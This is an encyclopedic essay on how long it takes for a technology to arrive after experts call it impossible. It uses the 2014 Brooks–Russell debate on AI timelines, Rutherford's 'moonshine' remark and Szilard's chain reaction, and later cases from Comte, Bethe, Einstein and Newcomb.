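# How long is the gap between experts calling a technology impossible and its arrival?

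## The disagreement between Brooks and Russell, and how to measure a gap

Eminent scientists and engineers have sometimes declared a technology impossible or very distant, then watched it appear. An *impossibility statement* is a dated public claim by a recognised expert that nobody can do a certain thing, that nobody can do it by known means, or that nobody will do it for a very long time. The *gap* is the time from that statement to a named later event, such as the first working model. Some writers on technology cite short gaps as a warning against trusting experts who rule things out. Others point to technologies that remain as far off as ever. Estimates of the usual gap depend on the historical record and on some choices about how to read it.

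### The exchange of November 2014

The question came up in a discussion of artificial intelligence on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's ideas. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had recently warned that AI might threaten human existence. Jaron Lanier (2014), a computer scientist and musician, responded to them in *The Myth Of AI*, a talk that Edge published on 14 November. He thought that the techniques of AI were useful, but that the story of a coming machine person was a mythology, close to religion, that harmed engineering and the economy. Edge's John Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words and listed eighteen commenters, including Rodney Brooks and Stuart Russell.

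Brooks is a roboticist whose earlier company, iRobot, makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He gave his view three days before Lanier's talk appeared, in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which the robotics news site Robohub republished from his later company's blog. He was writing about "volitional or intentional" AI, a machine with purposes of its own, whether kind or hostile. To succeed, especially at doing harm, such a machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could out-manipulate people, and enough insight into humans to outwit them. Brooks thought each of these was harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only just managed. He expected the work to take thousands of people and, "most likely, centuries", but he did not call it impossible. His estimate did not cover programs that recognise images or predict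 engine faults, where he thought recent progress was very real.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading textbook on AI, joined the Edge.org conversation late. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, notes that he had "now added" a reply. He argued from a single case. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed as "moonshine" the hope of drawing power from atoms, and the next day Leo Szilard conceived the neutron chain reaction. Russell concluded that the gap between an authoritative statement of impossibility and the insight that overturns it "may sometimes be measured not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours".

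Brooks and Russell can both be right. Brooks made a forecast about one technology, while Russell argued that a gap might be very short because at least one has been. One good example is enough to support that claim, and no number of long gaps could refute it. But we can't use it to estimate the gap for AI or anything else, so Russell's "may sometimes" is an accurate hedge. The two also timed different things. Brooks counted the centuries until a working machine, and Russell counted the hours until a man crossing a London street had an idea. Somebody could have had the decisive idea about volitional AI the week after Brooks published, and engineers could still need two hundred years to build on it.

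Russell himself did not expect AI to arrive soon. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked colleagues when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and Russell was among the 67.5 percent who chose "more than 25 years". He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe disclosed his answer in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, where they also retold the Rutherford story. This time they used it against anyone who claims that a powerful technology will *never* arrive, which fits the story better than Brooks's "centuries" had.

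Brooks and Russell disagreed mainly about what to do under uncertainty. Brooks told his readers to relax, and called worry about intentionally evil AI an immense waste of time. Russell thought a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal chance of disaster was reason enough to start work. Brooks's position was weakened by evidence he cited in the same essay, a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts had done no better than laymen, and the predictions clustered 15 to 25 years after the date they were made. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". Sotala replied in a comment that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident of a distant date either.

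MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) develops this point at the greatest length. A scientifically literate person in 1850 knew of many failed flying machines and had fair grounds to doubt that one would fly within 60 years, but no good grounds for saying that flight was centuries away. The Wright brothers flew 53 years later. MIRI granted that AI researchers might instead be in the position of someone thinking about flight in 1750, with 153 years to wait. The two positions look much alike to the people in them, because in both nobody knows how to do it. This weakens the case for Brooks's confidence, at least so far as he based it on the failures of other forecasters (he also argued from how slowly the parts of robotics had advanced), but it does not support an early date. Lanier had made the corresponding argument against the optimists, that people who know they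 are speeding up still cannot say they will arrive soon unless they know how far they have to go.

Few of the people worried about AI in 2014 were claiming an early date. MIRI compared the Edge comments with a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers were 2024 for a 10 percent chance of human-level AI, 2050 for 50 percent and 2070 for 90 percent. MIRI's director and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had set off much of the debate, both thought those dates put too little weight on later years. The sceptics mostly accepted that human-level machines were possible in principle. Utopia or Dystopia's *is ai a myth* (2014), a blog commentary from the same month, described the quarrel as one about timing and said Lanier himself expected humanlike machines by around 2100.

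### Four kinds of impossibility statement

"Impossible" covers several claims, and different events would overturn them.

| The claim | An example | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| A law of nature forbids it | No engine can give out more energy than it takes in | An error in the law, or in how the expert applied it |
| No known means will do it | More computing power will not by itself produce a machine with intentions (Brooks, 2014) | Success by one of the means known at the time |
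| It will not be practical | Power from the atom is "moonshine" (Rutherford, 1933) | A version that works well enough to be worth using |
| It will not come within N years | No malevolent AI in "the next few hundred years" (Brooks, 2014) | Arrival before the date |

A claim about known methods is the easiest to misjudge afterwards. If an expert truthfully says on Monday that no known method will work, and somebody finds a new one on Tuesday, the expert was still right about the methods known on Monday. MIRI distinguishes not knowing how to do something from knowing that nobody can do it. Listeners tend to hear the stronger claim, that nobody can do it, and some experts mean it, so anyone who tallies such cases has to check the exact words before counting one as a mistake.

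Some statements fit the table badly. The philosopher John Searle, who reviewed Bostrom's book that autumn, holds that a machine which only manipulates symbols can never have a mind. He argues on philosophical grounds that this is impossible in principle, and he would not accept a machine's behaviour, however impressive, as evidence against his claim. We can't measure the gap for this statement because there is no agreed event to mark its end.

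Other statements have an end point that is easy to mistake. The machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan said in October 2014 that neuroscience would need "decades or even hundreds of years" to understand the deep principles of the brain, and Brooks cited him with approval. Jordan's range is very wide, and he was predicting an advance in neuroscience. AI might arrive long before that, through methods that draw little on the brain, so treating his remark as a claim that AI is centuries away would measure the gap to the wrong event.

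### Idea, demonstration and use

Even with the wording settled, a technology's arrival can be dated in three ways. The *idea date* is when someone first thinks of the approach that later works. The *demonstration date* is when someone first shows the technology working, and the *use date* is when it first does a practical job outside the laboratory.

Rutherford's remark shows how much the choice of endpoint matters. The gap is about a day if measured to Szilard's idea, nine years if measured to the first working reactor, and about two decades if measured to the first nuclear power stations. All three are correct. Dafoe and Russell gave the first figure as less than 24 hours and added that detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed "a few years later", which is another possible endpoint between the idea and the machine. Quoting only the shortest gap shows how fast an idea can come,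 but very little about how fast a technology can. Since Rutherford was talking about a source of power, the date of use is arguably the most relevant endpoint.

Idea dates are also hard to use because nobody can tell which of many ideas will succeed until the technology works. Some technologies need more than one idea. Russell took his phrase for the decisive insight, a "miracle of understanding", from Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft who also commented on Edge. In March 2025 GeekWire reported Myhrvold's view that human-level AI still needed "at least one miracle", and that he had at various times put the number at three to five. If it needs several, the idea gap for human-level AI runs until the last of them, and one insight like Szilard's would not be enough to close it.

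A demonstration is easier to date if everyone agrees on what it has to demonstrate. Brooks pointed out that winged machines had been flying for more than a hundred years before one could land on a branch as a bird does. Someone who said in 1890 that no machine would ever fly was wrong by 1903, or arguably a century later if flying meant flying like a bird.

A gap is also different from a forecast error, although people often run the two together:

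- gap = date of the event − date of the statement
- forecast error = date the expert predicted − date of the event

If an engineer predicts a machine in 50 years and it arrives in two, the gap is two years and the error is 48. If an engineer says a machine won't arrive within 100 years and it arrives after 110, the gap is 110 years but the forecast was correct. If an expert says "never" and the machine arrives, there is a gap but no error in years, because the expert gave no date. Brooks's "centuries" sets only a minimum error. If volitional AI arrived in 2064, the gap would be 50 years and the error at least 150, taking "centuries" to mean two or more.

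### From one case to a rate

Estimating the *typical* gap requires a *base rate*, which is how often, or how fast, something has happened across a whole class of comparable cases. Individual cases are not enough, however well measured. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's First Law has the form of a base rate. According to Clarke, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". The blogger Scott Alexander used the law, half in jest, to open Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of a later book by Russell. But as Clarke worded it, the law gives no count to support it. It also leaves out time, so a scientist whose "impossible" is proved wrong after three hundred years counts against the profession just as much as Rutherford does.

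A base rate comes from a set of past cases, called the *reference class*, which somebody has to choose. Brooks's 2014 claim could belong with all impossibility statements by physicists and engineers, with statements about machines that copy what animals do, or with past predictions about AI alone. The first class includes Rutherford and makes Brooks look rash. He looks sensible in the last, which includes the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, because forecasters have long tended to place human-level AI about two decades ahead. Arithmetic cannot settle which class is right, so whoever chooses one has to argue that its cases resemble the new one in the respects that determine how long a technology takes to arrive.

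Any class will include some *censored cases*, whose outcomes have not yet occurred, so only a minimum for each gap is known. Similarly, when a medical trial ends with some patients still alive, statisticians know only that those patients survived at least a certain number of months. Brooks's statement is a censored case. If the event is a machine that meets all of his conditions, including dexterous hands, then as of October 2026 the gap is at least about eleven years and eleven months, and nobody yet knows how much longer it will be.

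Leaving such cases out makes the gap look much shorter. Imagine ten impossibility statements, all a century old. Events overturned four of them, after 1, 3, 10 and 30 years, and the other six still stand. Someone who collects only famous reversals will correctly calculate an average gap of 11 years for those four. The median gap for all ten is more than 100 years, because over half have already lasted that long.

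A full answer would therefore start from a list of impossibility claims collected without regard to how they turned out. It could include every such claim in a fixed set of journals and newspapers over a fixed period. Each entry would need the date, the speaker's exact words and the event that would count as arrival, chosen before anyone checked whether that event had happened. Most entries would probably be obscure. Rutherford's remark is well known largely because of what Szilard did the next day, but the list would also have to include a physicist who said something similar in 1933 about an idea that was never realized.

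## Rutherford and Szilard in 1933

Ernest Rutherford deduced the existence of the atomic nucleus in 1911, and by 1933 he was running the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked under him, had recently split lithium atoms with a beam of protons. The experiment put them on the front page of a popular newspaper, as New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* recounts. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford opened a discussion of atomic transmutation, the turning of one element into another, at the British Association's meeting in Leicester. He made the "moonshine" remark there. Eighty-one years later, Russell compared it with Brooks's "centuries".

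### What Rutherford said at Leicester

The Times reported the speech the next morning, and the physics blog Backreaction reproduces the passage in *Advent calendar #23* (2011). Rutherford said that these processes might release far more energy than the proton had supplied, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way. He called it a poor and inefficient way of producing energy, and said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power "was talking moonshine". He added that the work was still worth doing for what it revealed about atoms.

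Other versions dropped the qualifiers almost at once. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature* of 16 September, signed A. F., reduced the passage to a "timely word of warning" that hopes of atomic power were "the merest moonshine". In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) printed a cable on 13 September reporting that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes* gives the wording most people now repeat, which calls the energy "a very poor kind of thing". It traces this wording to The Times of 12 September, although the sentences differ from those on Backreaction. Another version, cited to the New York Times of the same day, limits the claim to "the means at present at our disposal". The versions vary so much that it would be unwise to rest an argument on any single word.

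The broadest version appears in A. S. Eve's 1939 biography of Rutherford, which the editors of Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quote in a footnote. In this version, Rutherford says that physicists cannot control atomic energy well enough to give it commercial value, and that he thinks they are "not likely ever" to do so.

Rutherford seems to have made two different claims of impossibility, and only the second was wrong. The first, qualified by "in these processes" and "on the average", was about known means, specifically firing charged particles at atoms. The second, without those qualifiers or with Eve's "not likely ever", was that atomic power would never be practical by any method.

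### Why a proton beam loses energy

When a proton enters a nucleus of ordinary lithium, the two together break into two helium nuclei. The products weigh slightly less than the ingredients, and the lost mass reappears as energy of motion. In atomic mass units, using modern values:

- before: 7.0160 (lithium) + 1.0078 (hydrogen, whose nucleus is the proton) = 8.0238
- after: 2 × 4.0026 (helium) = 8.0052
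- lost mass: 0.0186 units, equivalent to about 17.3 million electronvolts

An electronvolt is the energy a proton gains when it is accelerated through one volt. *Atomic Transmutation* records that, at Leicester, Cockcroft and Walton described an apparatus that could give protons 700,000 electronvolts. A proton that hits its target releases about 25 times that energy, which is what Rutherford meant by "very much more energy" in the first half of his sentence.

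However, nearly all the protons fail to react. Each reaction yields 18 million electronvolts (the 17.3 released plus the 0.7 that the proton brought), so about one proton in 25 would have to react just to recover the energy given to the beam. The real proportion was tiny, because a nucleus occupies very little of an atom and its positive charge repels the positively charged proton. Even a proton on course for a nucleus usually fails to get in.

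The earlier gold foil experiment that provided evidence for the nucleus gives some idea of the odds. Only about 1 in 20,000 of the alpha particles (helium nuclei) fired through the very thin foil swerved through a large angle, according to *Ernest Rutherford* (MacGregor, 2011). If protons reacted with lithium that often, the experimenter would put in 20,000 × 0.7 = 14,000 million electronvolts to get back 18 million, a return of about 0.13 percent. The actual return would be far lower, because an alpha particle can swerve without touching the nucleus, but a proton has to enter it to react. A thicker target doesn't help much, since the protons lose energy to its electrons and soon move too slowly to react.

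Rutherford's narrow claim was therefore true, and it still is. Backreaction compares his critics' hopes to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Nobody has yet drawn net power from a proton beam striking a target of light atoms. If the gap ends only when someone does, it is a censored case that has lasted 93 years so far.

### Szilard's chain reaction

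Leo Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring, soon after the Reichstag fire. He was in London without a post, helping other refugee scholars find work, when he read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech. He thought about it as he walked around the city. By his own account, he stopped at a red light on Southampton Row, and the idea came to him as he crossed.

Szilard was thinking about neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered at Cambridge the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it and electrons do not slow it down. It can drift through solid matter until a nucleus absorbs it. He imagined an element whose nuclei would split on absorbing one neutron and release two. Each of those could split another nucleus, giving four neutrons, then eight. A physicist interviewed for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, calculated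 that there would be about a thousand neutrons after ten steps and a million after twenty.

A chain reaction avoids Rutherford's objection because the experimenter supplies only the first few neutrons and the reaction makes the rest. Bombarding atoms with a proton beam uses more energy than it releases because the experimenter has to accelerate every proton, including the thousands that miss.

A chain reaction continues only if enough neutrons go on to release others. Some escape through the surface of the material, and others end up in nuclei that release no new neutrons. Physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons in the next generation that each neutron leads to. If *k* is 0.9, a thousand neutrons become 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is exactly 1, it runs steadily, as in a power station. If *k* is 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold in a hundred generations.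 A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. For a suitable material, *k* reaches 1 at a certain mass, called the critical mass. Szilard believed that he was the first to work out this concept, in his 1934 patent application.

People had known for decades that atoms held a great deal of energy. Herbert Anderson, a physicist who later worked with Szilard and Enrico Fermi, tells this part of the story in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974). H. G. Wells knew in 1913 that uranium releases about a million times more energy per atom in radioactive decay than ordinary fuel does in burning, but extremely slowly. In his novel *The World Set Free*, scientists find a way to speed up this decay in 1933. Szilard read the book in 1932 and regarded it as fiction. In his own chain reaction, neutrons would break the nuclei directly, so there was no need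 to speed up natural decay.

However, Szilard's idea depended on an element with the right property, and in 1933 nobody knew of one. It would be another five years before anyone knew that a nucleus could undergo fission, meaning split into two large pieces. For this reason, Alex Wellerstein, the historian who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, asks whether the idea amounted to an atomic bomb, or even to a reactor. It is probably best to call it the principle behind both, still lacking a suitable element.

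### Five years without the right element

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, explains where one might look for such an element. Medium-sized nuclei hold together most tightly, so breaking up a very heavy nucleus releases energy. Special cases also exist among the ten or twelve lightest elements, where binding strength varies irregularly.

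Szilard began with beryllium, a light element. According to the published masses, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the pieces it could break into, so he thought a passing neutron might be enough to split it. But the published mass of helium was wrong. Hans Bethe later found the error, and beryllium turned out to be stable.

Szilard first applied for patents on 12 March 1934. His provisional application of that spring, as he quoted it in a 1957 letter, named uranium and thorium as elements with the necessary instability. Uranium was the right element, but he did not pursue it. At some point he decided to have all 92 elements tested one by one, and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for the £2,000 he thought this would cost. Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. Other physicists were not much interested, and Patrick Blackett told him to try Russia.

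The £2,000 might have brought the discovery of fission forward by years, but a hired assistant working through a list of elements could easily have missed it, just as Fermi did. Fermi fired neutrons at uranium in Rome in 1934 and, as MacGregor notes, could make no clear sense of the results.

The last candidate was indium. It showed more kinds of radioactivity than expected under neutron bombardment, and Szilard spent two weeks in Rochester, New York, finding an explanation that did not involve the nucleus splitting. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent on the chain reaction, and asked to withdraw it because he could not make the process work. Anderson dates the discovery of uranium fission, by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin, to 22 December.

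There was a second one-day gap in 1938, and this time Szilard was wrong. He had spent five years on the idea and understood it better than anyone, yet he stopped believing in it the day before Hahn and Strassmann found the reaction it needed. He had no way of knowing how close they were. If the idea could seem hopeless to its inventor at that point, an outside expert had little chance of seeing in 1933 or 1938 that it was the one that would work.

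### From fission to a working reactor

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist at Princeton. He saw at once that it should release neutrons. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than medium-sized ones, so when uranium splits, the two fragments have excess neutrons. On 26 January he sent the Admiralty a telegram to keep the patent in force.

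Fermi, by then at Columbia University in New York, reasoned similarly but was much less sure. Szilard wanted the subject kept secret and asked the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi so. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if you might die of it.

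Szilard is our only source for the ten per cent figure. He told the story on tape in about 1960, and it reflects well on him. Anderson's account makes the figure believable but also makes Fermi look less dismissive. Fermi raised the possibility of neutron emission at a meeting in Washington on 26 January, and three days later he gave Anderson a list of experiments to begin right away. Anderson adds that nothing known at the time guaranteed that the neutrons would appear. Giving something a ten per cent chance is not calling it impossible, and Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable. A forecaster who gives ten different things a ten per cent chance each should expect one of them to happen, so we can't tell from a single forecast whether Fermi was too cautious.

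Szilard and Walter Zinn answered the first half of the question at Columbia on 3 March 1939. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, which he used with a block of beryllium shipped from Oxford. Radium's gamma rays knock slow neutrons out of beryllium, as he had helped to establish in 1934 while investigating the wrong element. He and Zinn exposed uranium to these slow neutrons and, in a single afternoon, detected fast neutrons that could only have come from fission.

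Russell's reply to Brooks refers to this experiment. Szilard and Zinn showed that fission releases fast neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. A French group under Frédéric Joliot found the same thing independently and published first, on 18 March. Fission itself had already been demonstrated by Otto Frisch, who detected the energy of the splitting nuclei in Copenhagen by 15 January, and by Anderson, who did the same at Columbia on 25 January. Szilard and Zinn's experiment did not produce a chain reaction, since the uranium went on splitting only while the radium source supplied neutrons.

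Nobody yet knew whether *k* could reach 1. Anderson recalled that none of these first experiments was really conclusive. He, Fermi and Szilard then tried uranium in water, which slows neutrons down and so helps them cause fission, and found that the uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed. They were inclined to think this mixture would sustain a chain reaction until George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out that the water itself absorbed too many neutrons. Szilard turned to graphite, and his calculations in July 1939 looked promising. Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

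| Event | Date | Gap from Rutherford's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's idea, on the usual dating | 12 September 1933 | 1 day |
| Szilard's first patent application | 12 March 1934 | 6 months |
| Discovery of fission | 22 December 1938 | 5 years 3 months |
| Fast neutrons from fission (Szilard and Zinn) | 3 March 1939 | 5.5 years |
| First reactor | 2 December 1942 | 9 years |
| First nuclear weapon | 1945 | about 12 years |
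| Electricity from a reactor | 1951 | 18 years |

The demonstration date is that of the Chicago reactor, the first device to show that a chain reaction could run. The bomb was arguably the first practical use, but the earliest candidate for practical use as a power source is 1951, when, according to MacGregor, a reactor first generated electricity. That was still an experiment, and power stations followed a few years later.

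The later steps might well have taken longer in peacetime. After 1939, a government at war or preparing for it backed the work, as did a project with enormous funds. Szilard had failed to raise £2,000 for the same idea a few years earlier.

### How good is the evidence for the one-day gap?

Newspapers recorded Rutherford's speech at the time, but Szilard's memory is our only source for what happened between the speech and the patent application of March 1934. In the taped account, he says he read the speech in the newspapers, thought about it while walking the streets, and had the idea at the traffic light. He places this "about the time of" the British Association meeting but does not give the day.

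Richard Rhodes, in *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of his book *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, dates Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction to Tuesday 12 September 1933, and most later writers repeat that date. The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, a BBC talk, points out that Szilard gave two accounts. In one, he had the idea immediately after reading The Times on 12 September. In the other, he thought about the problem for weeks, in his hotel room and on walks, and found the answer in early October. Jardine prefers October, though she calls this surmise. One reason is that Szilard said a heavy cold had kept him away from Rutherford's lecture on the 11th, and a man that ill seems unlikely to have been out walking the next morning.

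OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a page from the US Department of Energy, is less specific than Rhodes and gives the date only as September 1933. The place is also in doubt. Rhodes writes that Szilard crossed the street by Russell Square. *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, from UC San Diego, which keeps his papers, puts him at the other end of Southampton Row, at the corner of High Holborn, but says that nobody knows the exact spot.

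The patent applications are much firmer evidence. Szilard filed the first on 12 March 1934, and by his own later account he applied that spring for one that described the chain reaction and its critical size. The idea gap was therefore a day if Rhodes is right, three or four weeks if Jardine is right, and about six months if we trust only the patent applications. Russell's "hours" can be right only if Rhodes's date is. His broader point, that the decisive idea can come very soon after an expert rules a technology out, holds for all three dates.

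The patent had little effect on later events. Szilard assigned it to the Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret, and he later explained that he expected a chain reaction to make violent explosions possible. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of research on Szilard's predictions and secrecy efforts, finds it unclear whether he meant to hide the technology or to interest the military in it, and concludes that the patent did neither. Szilard still deserves credit as a forecaster for foreseeing a weapon of enormous power eleven years before anyone built one.

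### Did Rutherford mean it?

In *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine": What did Rutherford Really Mean?* (2011), the historian of science John Jenkin argued that Rutherford did not believe his own public statements. According to Backreaction's summary of the paper, Jenkin held that Rutherford knew there might be ways to harness nuclear energy, especially with neutrons. Jenkin argued that Rutherford talked down the prospect as "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" it, because he foresaw a new weapon and a dreadful war.

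Two sources offer some support for this. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford feared that someone would release the energy of the nucleus before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. MacGregor cites the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, who found that Rutherford closely followed the work of Fermi and Niels Bohr, and that some of Rutherford's remarks confirm he knew energy might be extracted from atoms.

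A reader of Backreaction objected in the comments that scientists are too ambitious to suppress a great discovery for such reasons. This is weak as a general rule, since Szilard spent much of 1939 trying to keep results out of print. The rest of Rutherford's speech is a better reason for doubt. According to *Atomic Transmutation*, he also told the audience at Leicester that the neutron would certainly prove "a very powerful weapon of research", and explained how bombarding beryllium produces neutrons. He is unlikely to have said this if he was trying to steer physicists away from neutrons. He could also have feared atomic weapons as a possibility and still sincerely thought that nobody was likely to make one.

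Rutherford also had doubts before the neutron was discovered. In *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper interview, he doubted that anyone could tame the atom to do the world's work. Time's *England's Intelligentsia*, which covers a British Association meeting apparently held the same year, gives the scientific reason: no laboratory method had changed the rate of radioactive decay at all. That was correct, and it was enough to justify a physicist's pessimism in 1923 without any secret policy. Jenkin's reading of the later statements is possible, but the record fits at least as well with the simpler reading that Rutherford said what he thought.

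If Jenkin is right, Rutherford was being discreet, and his remark shouldn't count as evidence of how well experts judge what is possible. If Jenkin is wrong, Rutherford's judgement was sound about proton beams but poor about other ways of getting energy from atoms.

### What the case can support

The 1923 interview raises another problem with the one-day gap. If Rutherford doubted in 1923 that anyone would harness the atom, and still doubted it in 1933, we could measure the gap from either date. From 1923 it is ten years to Szilard's idea, 19 to the reactor and 28 to electricity. An expert who repeats a doubt for a decade will very likely have repeated it shortly before someone proves it wrong, so measuring from the last repetition makes the gap look short no matter how long the expert has held the doubt.

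The gap was only one day partly because Rutherford's speech prompted Szilard's idea. Szilard said that reading about the speech in the newspaper set him thinking, and Anderson, who knew him, thought that pronouncements of this kind irritated him into trying to prove them wrong. The short gap therefore doesn't suggest that such ideas come along all the time.

Even with those cautions, the case shows that a new approach can appear within months, and perhaps within a day, of a leading expert's dismissal. To learn how often that happens, we would need to know how many other dismissals prompted a clever and stubborn reader to look for a solution, and how many of those readers found nothing or chose an idea that failed, as beryllium did for Szilard.

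## Other reversals, broken promises and claims that still stand

Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power is one of several claims of impossibility that proved wrong and that survive in the expert's own publication or a report from the time. In five other cases, the first demonstration came between eight weeks and eighty years after the claim. Experts have also promised technologies that arrived decades late or have yet to arrive, and some claims of impossibility have stood for more than two centuries.

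### Stars, neutrinos and gravitational lenses

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued in *Cours de philosophie positive* that we know the stars only by sight. We could therefore learn their shapes, distances, sizes and motions, but "we shall never be able by any means to study their chemical composition", in the translation on the web page *Bad Philosophy*. Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen found a way to do it in 1859. Each element absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths, so the dark lines in the Sun's spectrum show which elements it contains. Astronomers applied the method to other stars within a few years.

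Comte was right that astronomers had only light to work with, and a physics page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) points out that looking at a spectrum is still visual observation. He had a sensible rule that a question is open if it comes down to visual observation and closed if it clearly needs something else, and that anyone who can't tell which should suspend judgement. He should have suspended judgement on what stars are made of, since nobody had shown that starlight carries no chemical information. In the same chapter he predicted that astronomers would soon measure the distances to several stars, and Friedrich Bessel measured the first in 1838. Comte also said that nobody would ever know a star's temperature, but astronomers now estimate it from the star's spectrum.

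In 1934, the physicists Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls made a narrower claim about the neutrino, a particle that theorists had proposed but nobody had seen. In an interview that Web of Stories recorded in 1996, Bethe recalled their conclusion that a neutrino could be detected only if it hit a nucleus and made an electron come out, which was so unlikely that probably nobody would ever observe it. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected neutrinos on 14 June 1956, according to BBC Science Focus' *Wolfgang Pauli and the discovery of the neutrinos*. They used the kind of reaction that Bethe and Peierls had described, but they placed their detector beside a nuclear reactor, which gives off enormous numbers of neutrinos. Bethe said that he and Peierls had been right about the method but "fortunately quite wrong" that nobody would ever observe it. Their claim and Rutherford's both failed because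 of the nuclear chain reaction, so the two cases are not independent evidence about how often experts err.

It took much longer to show that Albert Einstein was wrong. His general theory of relativity implies that a star's gravity bends passing light, so a star exactly in front of a more distant one should act as a lens. According to Einstein Online's *A brief history of gravitational lensing*, he derived the formulae some 24 years before he published them, and published them only because an amateur named Rudi Mandl kept pressing him. In the resulting note, *Lens-Like Action of a Star by the Deviation of Light* (1936), he wrote that there was "no hope of observing this phenomenon directly", because stars are so far apart. Earlier writers on the subject had thought the same.

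The astronomer Fritz Zwicky almost immediately proposed looking for lensing by whole galaxies instead of single stars. Astronomers found the first galaxy lens in 1979, five years after he died. From 1993 they also recorded stars brightening for a few weeks as another object passed in front. A team led by Kailash Sahu observed one star shifting the apparent position of another and published the result in June 2017, SpaceNews reported. National Geographic describes this as the scenario Einstein had laid out. The gap is 43 years if any gravitational lens counts, and just over 80 if a star must visibly bend another star's light.

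Zwicky thought of a way round Einstein's objection within months at most, as Szilard had with Rutherford's. Szilard's idea led to a working reactor in nine years, while astronomers took more than forty to confirm Zwicky's.

### Newcomb and the Wright brothers

The astronomer Simon Newcomb was "an authority who was quoted the world over", according to Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*. In September 1901, he wrote in *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in McClure's Magazine, that a machine able to carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force". He expected a watchmaker to build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

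Newcomb returned to the subject in The Independent, a weekly magazine, on 22 October 1903, according to Today in Science History. Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had just failed to get a piloted machine into the air. Newcomb's argument survives in a chapter of his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* that he took mainly from the article. He claimed that no "combination of known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could make a practicable machine for flying men long distances. He considered this about as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. But he thought the twentieth century might reveal natural forces that would carry people between continents far faster than a bird.

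His main argument was about size. Take two flying machines of the same design, one of them *L* times as long as the other in every dimension:

- its weight is L³ times as great
- its wing area is L² times as great
- each square foot of wing therefore has to support L times as much weight

If a watchmaker builds a flying machine that can lift a button and then doubles all its dimensions, the new machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. After enough doublings, the machine can't lift itself.

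The arithmetic is correct, but the lift from a wing also grows with the square of its speed. A machine L times as long can therefore support itself by flying √L times as fast. If a toy flies at three miles an hour, a version 100 times as long needs about 30, roughly the airspeed of the Wrights' first aeroplane. Newcomb himself explained earlier in the chapter that a slightly tilted plate will bear any weight if it moves fast enough. He objected that a fast machine could never land, because it would fall as soon as it slowed down, and he believed that no inventor had described a convincing solution. The Wrights had already landed safely from hundreds of glides in 1902.

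Newcomb's argument about engines was stronger. The power needed for level flight is drag multiplied by speed. If the larger machine keeps the same shape and the same angle to the air, its drag rises in proportion to its weight, so the power it needs per pound also rises as √L. The toy's full-sized version needs ten times as much power per pound. Newcomb calculated that steam engines produce less power per pound as they get bigger, which made a large steam-powered aeroplane look hopeless. But the Wrights used a petrol engine. This was a known form of machinery, since cars already ran on petrol in 1903, yet when Newcomb asked what might drive a machine of "steel, cloth, and wire", he considered only electricity and steam.

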